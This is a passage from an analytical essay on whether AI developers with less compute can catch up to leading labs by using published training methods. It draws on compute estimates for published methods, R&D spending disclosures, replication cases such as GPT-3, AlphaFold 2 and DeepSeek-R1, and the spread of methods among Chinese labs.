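Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress has favoured large scale but question why. They begin with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. In this model, better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them.

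Suppose one developer has T = 10 and another has T = 100, and A rises from 10 to 100. The smaller developer's capability stays at 100, while the larger one's rises from 1,000 to 10,000. In this example, publishing any algorithm would not help the smaller developer until it bought more chips.

But they also suggest that the bias may result from what researchers were looking for. Compute budgets were growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that would bring gains in bigger runs, and little reason to work on getting the most out of a small one. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods for small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

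Cunningham and colleagues say the MIT results show "conclusively" that a model with scale-invariant progress is wrong. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from models of 29 million parameters. Their point about selection holds either way, and it limits what the history can predict. Selection doesn't change who gained from the Transformer and Chinchilla papers, since a method that favours large budgets does so regardless of why people looked for it. However, developers who are short of chips could publish methods that favour small budgets. The leaders could read those papers too, but they would gain less from them, so the gap would narrow.

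## Can labs with little compute discover, test and copy methods?

Developers with few chips can publish methods for small budgets only if they can find them, and finding them takes compute. Somebody has to discover a new method, usually after trying many ideas that fail. Developers that want to use it then have to test it with their own data, chips and model sizes, and pay for a full training run. A good paper spares readers most of the work of discovery and some of the testing, because they can start from settings that worked. They still have to pay for the training run, although the method may make it cheaper.

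A developer only has to check a method at the scale it plans to use. If it will train with 10^25 FLOP, it can ignore how the method performs at 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a leader and a follower each run tests that use a thousandth of the compute of their largest model. Each can run 500 tests with half the compute needed to train that model. So a lab with a tenth of the compute can try as many ideas as its rival, though on smaller models. It is at a disadvantage when a good idea looks bad in small tests, which can easily happen if the idea's multiplier grows with compute.

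### The compute behind published methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 methods used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett chose these models because they were the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. The list contains methods the developers used, whether or not other researchers cite them often.

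For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models in side experiments. Barnett also estimated the speed of the hardware, since some methods need many chips at once but only briefly. The table gives a few examples and converts the speeds into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, at about 10^15 operations per second each.

| Method | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
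|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| PTD-P (splits one model across thousands of chips) | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| FP8-LM (trains with less precise numbers) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | unknown |

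The Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips. A lab with 10^23 FLOP, the amount the university group has in the running example, could repeat them 2,500 times. About half of the 36 methods took no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. By Barnett's figures, 29 of the 36 took less than 10^23 FLOP. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

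Nine of the methods took almost no computation to develop. Most do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can show that they work without training a whole model. But several of the nine have to be tested on a large cluster because they are designed to spread a model over many chips. A university would struggle to invent such a method and would have little use for it.

Discovery is getting more expensive. Among methods whose discovery took more than negligible compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. The compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must have been spending more. Seven methods took over 10^23 FLOP, six of them from October 2023 or later. If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That is ten times the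 university group's whole budget and a tenth of the follower's.

These figures probably understate how much compute discovery took, because they cover the experiments that researchers reported and leave out failures, preliminary work and the large-scale tests that other people ran later. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, so a lab with fewer chips might have managed with less compute. Barnett could not include methods that companies keep secret, and left out reinforcement learning.

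A small lab that could have run an experiment might not have thought of it. Barnett credits universities with only seven of the 36 methods, including AdamW and FlashAttention, and companies with the rest. Some of those companies were small, but the count fits Ho's observation that well-funded labs made most of the important discoveries.

The catalogue also includes a direct example of how much compute it takes to check a published method. A 2022 paper on "fill-in-the-middle", which trains a model to supply a missing passage from the text on either side, used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to validate the method in 2024, about a third more than the original paper. DeepSeek evidently still needed to test the method after reading that it worked. But it had enough compute for the test, which used about 3% of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek-V3 took, according to Epoch AI.

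### What followers still spend on experiments

Company accounts show how much compute goes into everything that precedes a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Both Chinese companies went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it into dollars, using assumptions about chip prices and how much of the chips' capacity the training used. Epoch AI had already combined press reports of OpenAI's total spending with similar estimates for OpenAI's models.

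| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.1 |

The companies spent the rest of the money on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never released. If followers could get everything they needed from other labs, they could skip nearly all of this, and the last column would be close to $1. Per dollar of final training, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 1.3 times as much as Z.ai. If these figures are taken at face value, copying of every kind saved the two followers far less than the tenfold that a perfect copier would save. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also takes the two companies'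 spending as a sign that borrowed knowledge doesn't replace experiments.

Denain and Wu call their evidence inconclusive. They have three data points with wide error bars, and MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding those models' training runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The figures also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations is probably smaller than their share of spending.

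The ratio also doesn't reflect how much more OpenAI spent in absolute terms. MiniMax spent about $110 million on everything other than final runs, and OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Some of that difference would exist even without copying, because a lab that trains smaller models can test its ideas on smaller ones. We can't calculate what copying saved MiniMax from the accounts, because they don't include what the same models would have cost it to build without help.

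### GPT-3

Particular cases come closer to answering that question. The table lists three models that other developers tried to match using very different amounts of information.

| Model | What followers could read | Early follower | Delay | Original's training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A detailed paper | OPT-175B, from Meta | 23 months | 3 × 10^23 |
| AlphaFold 2 | An outline from a conference talk | RoseTTAFold, from a university group | 7 months | 3 × 10^21 |
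| o1 | Almost nothing about the method | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 4 × 10^25 (a guess) |

The GPT-3 paper described the model's architecture, training process and settings. Ben Cottier, who studied GPT-3's spread for Rethink Priorities, estimates that publishing all the settings of such a model saves a copier about 8% of the total compute, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, used GPT-3's settings in its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and finished perhaps a month earlier as a result. It lost more time because of what OpenAI and others had not published. Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed the model by two months, and that the lack of a large enough dataset and of tools to build one delayed it by four weeks. Meta, which had more engineers, lost only about two weeks because of the lack of code.

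All of these effects are small next to a delay of 23 months. Compute was a much bigger obstacle. Cottier estimates that in a typical project of this kind, compute cost 16 times as much as staff and 31 times as much as gathering the raw text. EleutherAI had only donated compute, used about a third as much as GPT-3 did, and produced a model that did not match GPT-3.

Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's two years earlier. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, could account for most of that drop, and Cottier thinks published insights and open software also made the job easier. Chinchilla's scaling rule would have helped more than any detail in the GPT-3 paper, because it let a developer match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. But DeepMind published it in March 2022, too late for Meta's model.

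OpenAI seems to have held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delay probably slowed other developers significantly. A short delay can matter when developers such as Google and DeepMind have everything they need to start except a reason to.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At the end of 2020 it easily won CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that aren't yet public. DeepMind outlined the system in a talk but didn't publish a paper or code for another seven months.

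A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington tried to build something similar from the outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they knew about AlphaFold 2:

- It started from raw alignments of related protein sequences instead of statistics about them.
- It used attention, the mechanism behind the Transformer, to relate distant parts of a protein.
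- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances.
- It refined the positions of the atoms directly.
- Its developers had trained all of this as one system.

They did not know how the parts fitted together, so they tried many arrangements. The best one also kept a running estimate of the three-dimensional structure alongside the sequence and the distance map. Their paper on the resulting model, RoseTTAFold, came out on the same day as DeepMind's.

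Reading from a published graph, Ho put RoseTTAFold at about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the true structures and AlphaFold 2 at about 90. He estimated that RoseTTAFold took about half the training compute. Baek and colleagues thought their hardware might partly explain the remaining gap. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on pieces of them. They also pointed out that DeepMind had used several chips for days to make individual predictions, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip. The team was already experienced, as its earlier methods had come second in the contest.

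DeepMind's paper then gave other groups the details, along with code for running the model but not for training it. A year later, a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported that it had trained its own version from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2022) say in *HelixFold* that training the original took 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU cores. Baidu's team rewrote the software to use its chips more efficiently and cut the training time to as little as 5.3 days.

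An academic project called OpenFold also caught up, scoring 73.8 to AlphaFold 2's 74.6 on 90 targets from the next contest, a difference well within the margin of error. Its main problem was data, because DeepMind had not released the alignments used to train AlphaFold 2. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023), in *OpenProteinSet*, rebuilt them as part of a much larger public collection that took more than four million hours of computation. They still lacked the resources to repeat the whole training procedure, so they used DeepMind's released weights for the step in which a model predicts structures that then serve as training data.

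Published details mattered more for AlphaFold 2 than for GPT-3. With only an outline of the method, a leading academic group came within ten points of AlphaFold 2, and with the full paper several groups matched it. Some of them might have matched it without the paper, given another year. But academics could do this only because AlphaFold 2 took about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Universities apparently couldn't reproduce GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published how it built the model.

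### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. It works through a long chain of thought before it answers. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes how OpenAI did not publish the training method and showed users only a brief summary of the chain of thought. Rivals therefore had no published method to copy and could not easily train on o1's reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar benchmark scores, and published a paper on its training. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months. Ho had also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

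Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The guess assumes that OpenAI started from its existing model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning training. The factor of ten therefore mostly reflects the compute used to train the two base models, before the reasoning training. It doesn't show that DeepSeek did the reasoning training with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used.

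Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. That is about 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model, V3. There is no comparable figure for o1. V3 was unusually efficient. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks, because it lacked many of V3's architectural improvements. So DeepSeek could follow o1 cheaply largely because it already had a good base model.

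Distillation might also have helped, but R1's method seems to work without it. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said he couldn't completely rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs. But other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the method was probably good enough on its own.

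A full paper from OpenAI at o1's release could have saved DeepSeek four months at most, and probably less, since training takes time even when the method is known. OpenAI presumably had a working method some time before the release, and publishing it then might have saved DeepSeek more. Developers with fewer resources than DeepSeek would have had more to gain. They got a paper from DeepSeek instead, but it still left them with work to do. Weeks after R1 came out, Tunstall told Fortune (2025) that he hoped open projects could collectively "decipher the secrets of R1".

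### When AI models do the research

People came up with most of the ideas in these cases, and a lab with ten times the chips doesn't automatically have ten times as many good researchers. If AI models could do the research, a lab could add researchers by running more copies, so more compute would help it find methods as well as train models. In April, Ho warned that leading labs could use this to pull further ahead in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

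Suppose that ten times the research compute makes a year's discoveries worth twice as much. This figure is invented, but returns probably do diminish, because labs find the easiest ideas first. A leader and a follower start with a tenfold gap in training compute, and both use their models to automate research. If neither publishes, the gap in effective compute grows to 20 to 1 after a year. If the leader then publishes everything, the gap returns to 10 to 1. Automation would therefore make leaders' papers more valuable to followers and give leaders a stronger reason not to publish.

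The leaders have been buying the necessary hardware quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Much of this hardware serves customers, so the figures measure only how much research the leaders could automate.

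Evidence on whether the models are good enough is less favourable to the leaders. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But Epoch AI studies the AI industry and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks are a poor guide to how well a model would run training experiments. A lab can also benefit from a model that does only part of a researcher's job.

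Automation may change less than the simple calculation implies if experiments are the bottleneck. A thousand automated researchers can't learn much if they share enough chips for only ten experiments, and running the researchers takes up chips that could be used for more experiments. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90% of its R&D compute on things other than final training runs, so leading labs were using compute to develop methods well before models could do much of the work. Replacing people with models would speed this up most at labs with more chips than their staff can use well.

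Small labs can often rent the same models as everyone else, and might use them to search for methods like those in Barnett's catalogue that took little compute. They could also use them to copy methods, since AI agents can increasingly write and debug training code. The lack of such code delayed EleutherAI by about two months. EleutherAI also lacked two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3, and agents would not have fixed that shortage.

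## Who took up the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot published?

Chinese developers have fewer chips than the leading US labs but publish more about how they use them. Many release a long technical report with each model and cite the papers behind its components, so readers can trace a method from the company that described it to those that adopted it. Three of the best-documented methods came from DeepSeek. A fourth, the optimiser Muon, came from independent researchers, and Moonshot AI then showed that it worked on large models.

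This record undercounts adoption by the leading US labs, because they seldom disclose what they use. OpenAI or Anthropic may have used a method even if no document links the company to it.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a language model writes, it compares each new token with the earlier ones. For each earlier token, it stores a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. Storing them avoids recalculating them, but in long texts they take up a lot of a chip's fastest memory.

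DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024 to shrink this store. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model multiplies its representation of a token, h, by a matrix, W, to get a much shorter list of numbers, c = W × h. It stores c and a short key for the token's position, then rebuilds the full keys and values from c when it needs them. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, the model can reduce the computation this takes by merging part of the rebuilding into other calculations.

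How much memory this saves depends on what the developer used before. Standard attention has many "heads" working in parallel, each with its own keys and values. Meta's Llama models use grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. The table gives an example with 128 heads.

| Type of attention | Numbers stored per token in each layer |
|---|---|
| Standard, 128 numbers per key and per value | 32,768 |
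| Grouped-query, with eight shared sets | 2,048 |
| Latent, with 512 compressed numbers and 64 for position | 576 |

Switching to latent attention would cut storage 57-fold for a developer that used standard attention, but only 3.6-fold for one that used grouped-query attention. The saving comes mainly when a model runs, but it also matters in reinforcement learning, because the model must generate many answers during training.

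In *Inside Chinese AI labs* (2026), Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who visited 14 Chinese AI organisations that spring, call latent attention the clearest example of how methods spread in China. They write that it cut memory use by more than 93% and reached Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling-2.5 within about a year. That is too short for GLM-5, which came out in February 2026, 21 months after DeepSeek-V2. Outside China, the French developer Mistral AI used latent attention in its Large 3 model.

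Z.ai had to adapt DeepSeek's latent attention. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that it did worse than grouped-query attention in tests until Z.ai changed its optimiser to update each attention head at its own scale. Z.ai also used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, to reduce the computation that latent attention needs when the model generates text. Soon after Z.ai finished, DeepSeek released its V4 models, in April 2026, with a new attention design.

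### GRPO

GRPO, which DeepSeek first described in 2024, saves hardware during reinforcement learning. With the older standard method, PPO, a developer trains a second model, often as big as the first, to predict how well the first will do. This "value model" sets the standard for judging each answer. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question instead:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

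Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, and the two right ones score 1 while the six wrong ones score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, which is why the ByteDance team replaced such questions. The developer doesn't have to train a second model or keep one in memory, but does have to generate several answers to every question.

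Mistral AI used a modified GRPO for Magistral, its first reasoning model, and the research institute Ai2 based the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 on GRPO. DeepSeek still uses it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding with GRPO, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

### DeepSeek's sparse attention

Latent attention shrinks what a model stores about each token, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. In 2025 DeepSeek published a sparse attention method that reduces those comparisons. A small component called the indexer quickly scores each earlier token for relevance. The model then applies full attention, which takes more computation, only to the tokens with the highest scores. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it would apply full attention to 2% of a 100,000-token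 text.

The newsletter TheWhiteBox describes the computation per word as constant however long the text is, with only a slight loss of performance, but the computation is constant only for the full attention step. The indexer still has to score all the earlier tokens, so its computation per word grows with the length of the text.

Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that for GLM-5, Z.ai adopted sparse attention, latent attention, and DeepSeek's way of training a model to predict several tokens at once. Z.ai then reduced the indexing work in GLM-5.2 by having every four sparse-attention layers share one indexer, according to the references in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026).

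DeepSeek also kept improving the method. Its V4 models merge neighbouring tokens into single entries before the indexer scores them. At a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the stored memory that V3.2 did, even though V3.2 already had sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a further version in which some layers reuse the tokens that an earlier layer selected. Z.ai had already done something similar, but DeepSeek may have arrived at the idea independently.

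### Muon

The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. Each update to the matrix combines changes in different directions, some much stronger than others, and Muon makes them all about equally strong. It does this by replacing the update M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with UVᵀ.

Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it by repeatedly applying a formula that changes each strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. In its V4 models, DeepSeek uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for the first eight steps. These values raise a strength of 0.1 to 0.34 in one step and to 0.99 in the next, but further steps can push it away from 1. DeepSeek therefore finishes with two steps using a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which would raise a strength of 0.71 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

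Keller Jordan and six others posted the Muon optimiser on Jordan's website on 8 December 2024 (cited in *EnergyCal*, 2026). In early 2025, Moonshot's co-founder Yang Zhilin and 27 co-authors published "Muon is scalable for LLM training" (cited in *Monarch-Muon*, 2026). They estimated that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW.

DeepSeek credits both Moonshot and Z.ai. It took two additions from the Moonshot team, a steady shrinking of the parameters and a rescaling of the updates that let DeepSeek keep settings it had tuned for AdamW. Both spared DeepSeek some experiments. Z.ai, which already used Muon in GLM-4.5, contributed the idea of updating attention heads separately. DeepSeek adopted a form of this in V4.1-Flash seven months after the GLM-5 report, noting that it had also worked in GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

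Western researchers have worked on Muon too. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 Muon study by the American company Essential AI, several versions of Muon for training across many chips, and an April 2026 entry in an open contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. The contest entry updated attention heads in pairs.

| Method | First described | Documented users besides the originators |
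|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot, Z.ai, Ant Group, Mistral AI |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, 2024 | ByteDance, Mistral AI, Ai2 |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | DeepSeek, 2025 | Z.ai |
| Muon | Independent researchers, December 2024 | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Essential AI (in tests) |

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek became famous for its efficiency because of the cost of V3, which used latent attention but not the later sparse attention or Muon. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and calculated the cost by assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour.

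| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training of V3, and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told Congress that this earlier work included hundreds of experiments. The rent also doesn't cover salaries or the price of building a cluster. The total also excludes training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning, and any data that DeepSeek got through distillation.

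If DeepSeek spent as much on research and development compute per dollar of final training as MiniMax and Z.ai did, the cost of V3's final training would imply a compute budget of roughly $25 million to $45 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek hasn't published comparable accounts.

Developers who read DeepSeek's papers can avoid many of the costs that the $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out, so the figure is a better estimate of what V3 would cost a well-informed copier than of what it cost DeepSeek.

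### Do Chinese labs share a research pool?

Azhar and Petrovic describe a feedback loop in which Chinese labs adopt methods that others have tested. One of their examples is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model, which uses two efficiency techniques that DeepSeek pioneered and shared in 2024. Researchers also carry know-how between labs when they change jobs.

In principle, such a pool could help small labs a great deal, even if the leaders read everything in it. Suppose ten small labs can each test 100 ideas and a leader can test 1,000. If the small labs keep their results to themselves, the leader knows ten times as many results as any of them. If they publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, each small lab knows 1,000 results and the leader knows twice as many, or fewer if it had already tested some of the same ideas. The small labs gain less if they test the same ideas as one another,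 or if their small experiments don't predict what works in a large model. Pooling results also doesn't give any of them more compute for a final run.

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as standard scaling laws predict. Some of that gain may come from labs pooling their methods, but the prediction assumes that training methods stay about equally efficient over time. Azhar and Petrovic also estimate that China had about as much compute available for training at the end of 2025 as the US had in mid-2023. Aschenbrenner estimates that ordinary progress in algorithms makes compute 3.2 times as effective each year, which would compound to more than tenfold over those two and a half years. Progress shared by labs everywhere could therefore account for the whole gain, without any special contribution from Chinese openness.

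Lambert, another visitor on the same trip, wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that the Chinese community felt more like an ecosystem than a set of battling tribes. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that tribalism was real, and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Kevin Xu, who was also on the trip, wrote in Interconnected (2026) that the labs were divided over whether to keep releasing weights, especially for models with more than a trillion parameters.

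All three accounts treat ByteDance as the exception. It is large and rich, keeps its best models closed, and is the lab the others fear most, but it still contributes methods. Besides working on GRPO, its researchers published "hyper-connections", which widen the channel that carries information between a model's layers. DeepSeek found that these often made training unstable in models with many layers, so it added a mathematical constraint and used the constrained version in V4.

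These companies are also linked through people. Yang was once a student of Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.ai, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Many of the labs' researchers are doctoral students on placements of a year or two, and the labs let them publish with their universities. Several labs told Xu that academic conferences had become too slow to be a useful source of new ideas. These contacts make it hard to know whether Z.ai learned about Muon from Moonshot's paper or from somebody who worked on it.

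The labs still do a lot of research themselves. Some told Xu that for every chip they use for pretraining, they use one for post-training and three for research. Others said that research takes about half their compute.

Chinese labs also use American work. In V4, DeepSeek used an "attention sink", which lets an attention head ignore nearly all of a text, and cited OpenAI's 2025 work among its sources. It also cited work by the American start-up Thinking Machines for its method of merging specialist models. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, the visitors to China also met engineers who built models with Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic doesn't offer there.

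### Why they publish, and what holds them back

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained why the company published its methods in a 2024 interview with the Chinese news site 36Kr. He thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI's hadn't stopped others from catching up. He believed DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He also thought the company lost little by publishing, and that technical people found it rewarding when others followed their work.

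The head of another lab told Xu's group that releasing models keeps researchers honest, because anyone who says a model is good has to prove it to outsiders. Lambert heard that companies such as Ant Group and the delivery firm Meituan want a strong model for their own products, and that outside users find a released model's faults for free. These more practical reasons apply to weights more than to methods, but a company that releases weights can't easily hide the model's architecture.

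In the same interview, Liang said that the embargo on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. People at every Chinese lab Azhar and Petrovic visited told them that the lab didn't have enough compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Air Street Press reports that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, has said a lab with a very good infrastructure team might get the work of 2,000 chips out of 1,000. That gain would be impressive, but it would make up for only a small part of a tenfold shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

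The rest of the evidence mostly supports Chinese companies when they blame export controls, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, find that China's top developers, including DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. But money is a bigger problem for other Chinese developers than it was for DeepSeek. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States.

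Liang's estimate that DeepSeek has a fourfold handicap in training and data implies that chips aren't the only thing holding these companies back. In the V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek says that its post-training used no new algorithms and that all the substantial changes were in the data. A rival could copy the training procedure from the report and still lack the data that improved the model.

Another reason Moonshot manages with less, one of its engineers told Lambert, is that it is trying to catch up rather than push the frontier. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, also think that Chinese labs now have much more compute than when they trained their previous models, partly through data centres abroad and smuggled chips. These labs have fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of that compute for training.

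### Peers, leaders or both?

The documented gains went mostly to other followers. Z.ai took up three of the four methods by its own account or that of close observers, and all four in some form if one counts GRPO's general influence on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek got Muon and later improvements to it in return. In a November 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert wrote that some Chinese companies had started building such models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open models within about six months. DeepSeek's papers probably helped them, as did its released weights and the proof that a Chinese lab could do it.

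How much the leading labs gained from a published method depends on what they already knew, and they probably gained least from GRPO. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before DeepSeek used GRPO to replicate it with R1, so OpenAI already had a method that worked. Developers without one had far more to learn from the R1 paper.

It is harder to tell who took up the attention methods. Google offered models that could read a million tokens in early 2024, before DeepSeek introduced latent attention, so it either had its own ways of saving memory or had enough chips to do without them. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, says US labs initially applied more compute to an inefficient technique, which suggests that they had something to learn. US labs also serve far more customers than DeepSeek does, so any efficiency they took from its papers would save them more money.

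Muon gives the best reason to think that everyone could gain, because its inventors made it public from the start. If it doubles effective compute at every scale, a leader with ten times a follower's compute will still have ten times as much after both adopt it. OpenAI has since hired Jordan, so it presumably understands Muon well, but it hasn't disclosed whether it uses the method. Moonshot's paper added evidence that Muon works in large runs. A leader could have run the same tests with a fairly small share of its own chips, but they would have taken up a larger share of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's scarce supply.

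If the leading American labs had no equivalents of DeepSeek's attention methods and adopted DeepSeek's as quickly as Z.ai did, DeepSeek gave up an advantage over companies with far more chips. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes Chinese companies as much more open than American ones in some important ways, so outsiders can see which Chinese companies adopted the methods but have to guess which American ones did.

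## How far can compute-poor developers get with shared methods?

Outsiders can't see which labs took up which papers, but they can estimate how much the whole field gained from better methods by studying the finished models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by the MIT researchers Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, does this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of a model's performance comes from its training compute, how much from improvements that spread through the whole field, and how much from things only its developer knows.

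### What explains the differences between models

Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's training compute, c, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and adjusted the scores for guessing. Then they fitted this equation, where y is the score as a fraction:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

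The term δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures shared progress. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer, and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds because each extra point is harder to gain near the top of the scale.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. That raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, but only from 90% to 95%. Dividing any other term by 0.79 gives its equivalent in factors of ten of compute. Shared progress between the first period (up to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024) added 0.69 to the log-odds, so developers in the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute for the same score (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5).

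| Source of the difference | Size | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,321-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles | 32% for all models, 45% for major developers |
| Shared progress | 7.5x from the first period to the last | 3% to 10%, depending on the sample |
| Developer | Up to 61x | 14% to 34%, depending on the sample |
| Individual model | 41x between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 32% to 47%, depending on the sample |

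Shared progress explains few of the differences between models released in the same period because all their developers benefit from it. A method that every developer uses can be very valuable without explaining any of those differences.

### Why both sides can cite the study

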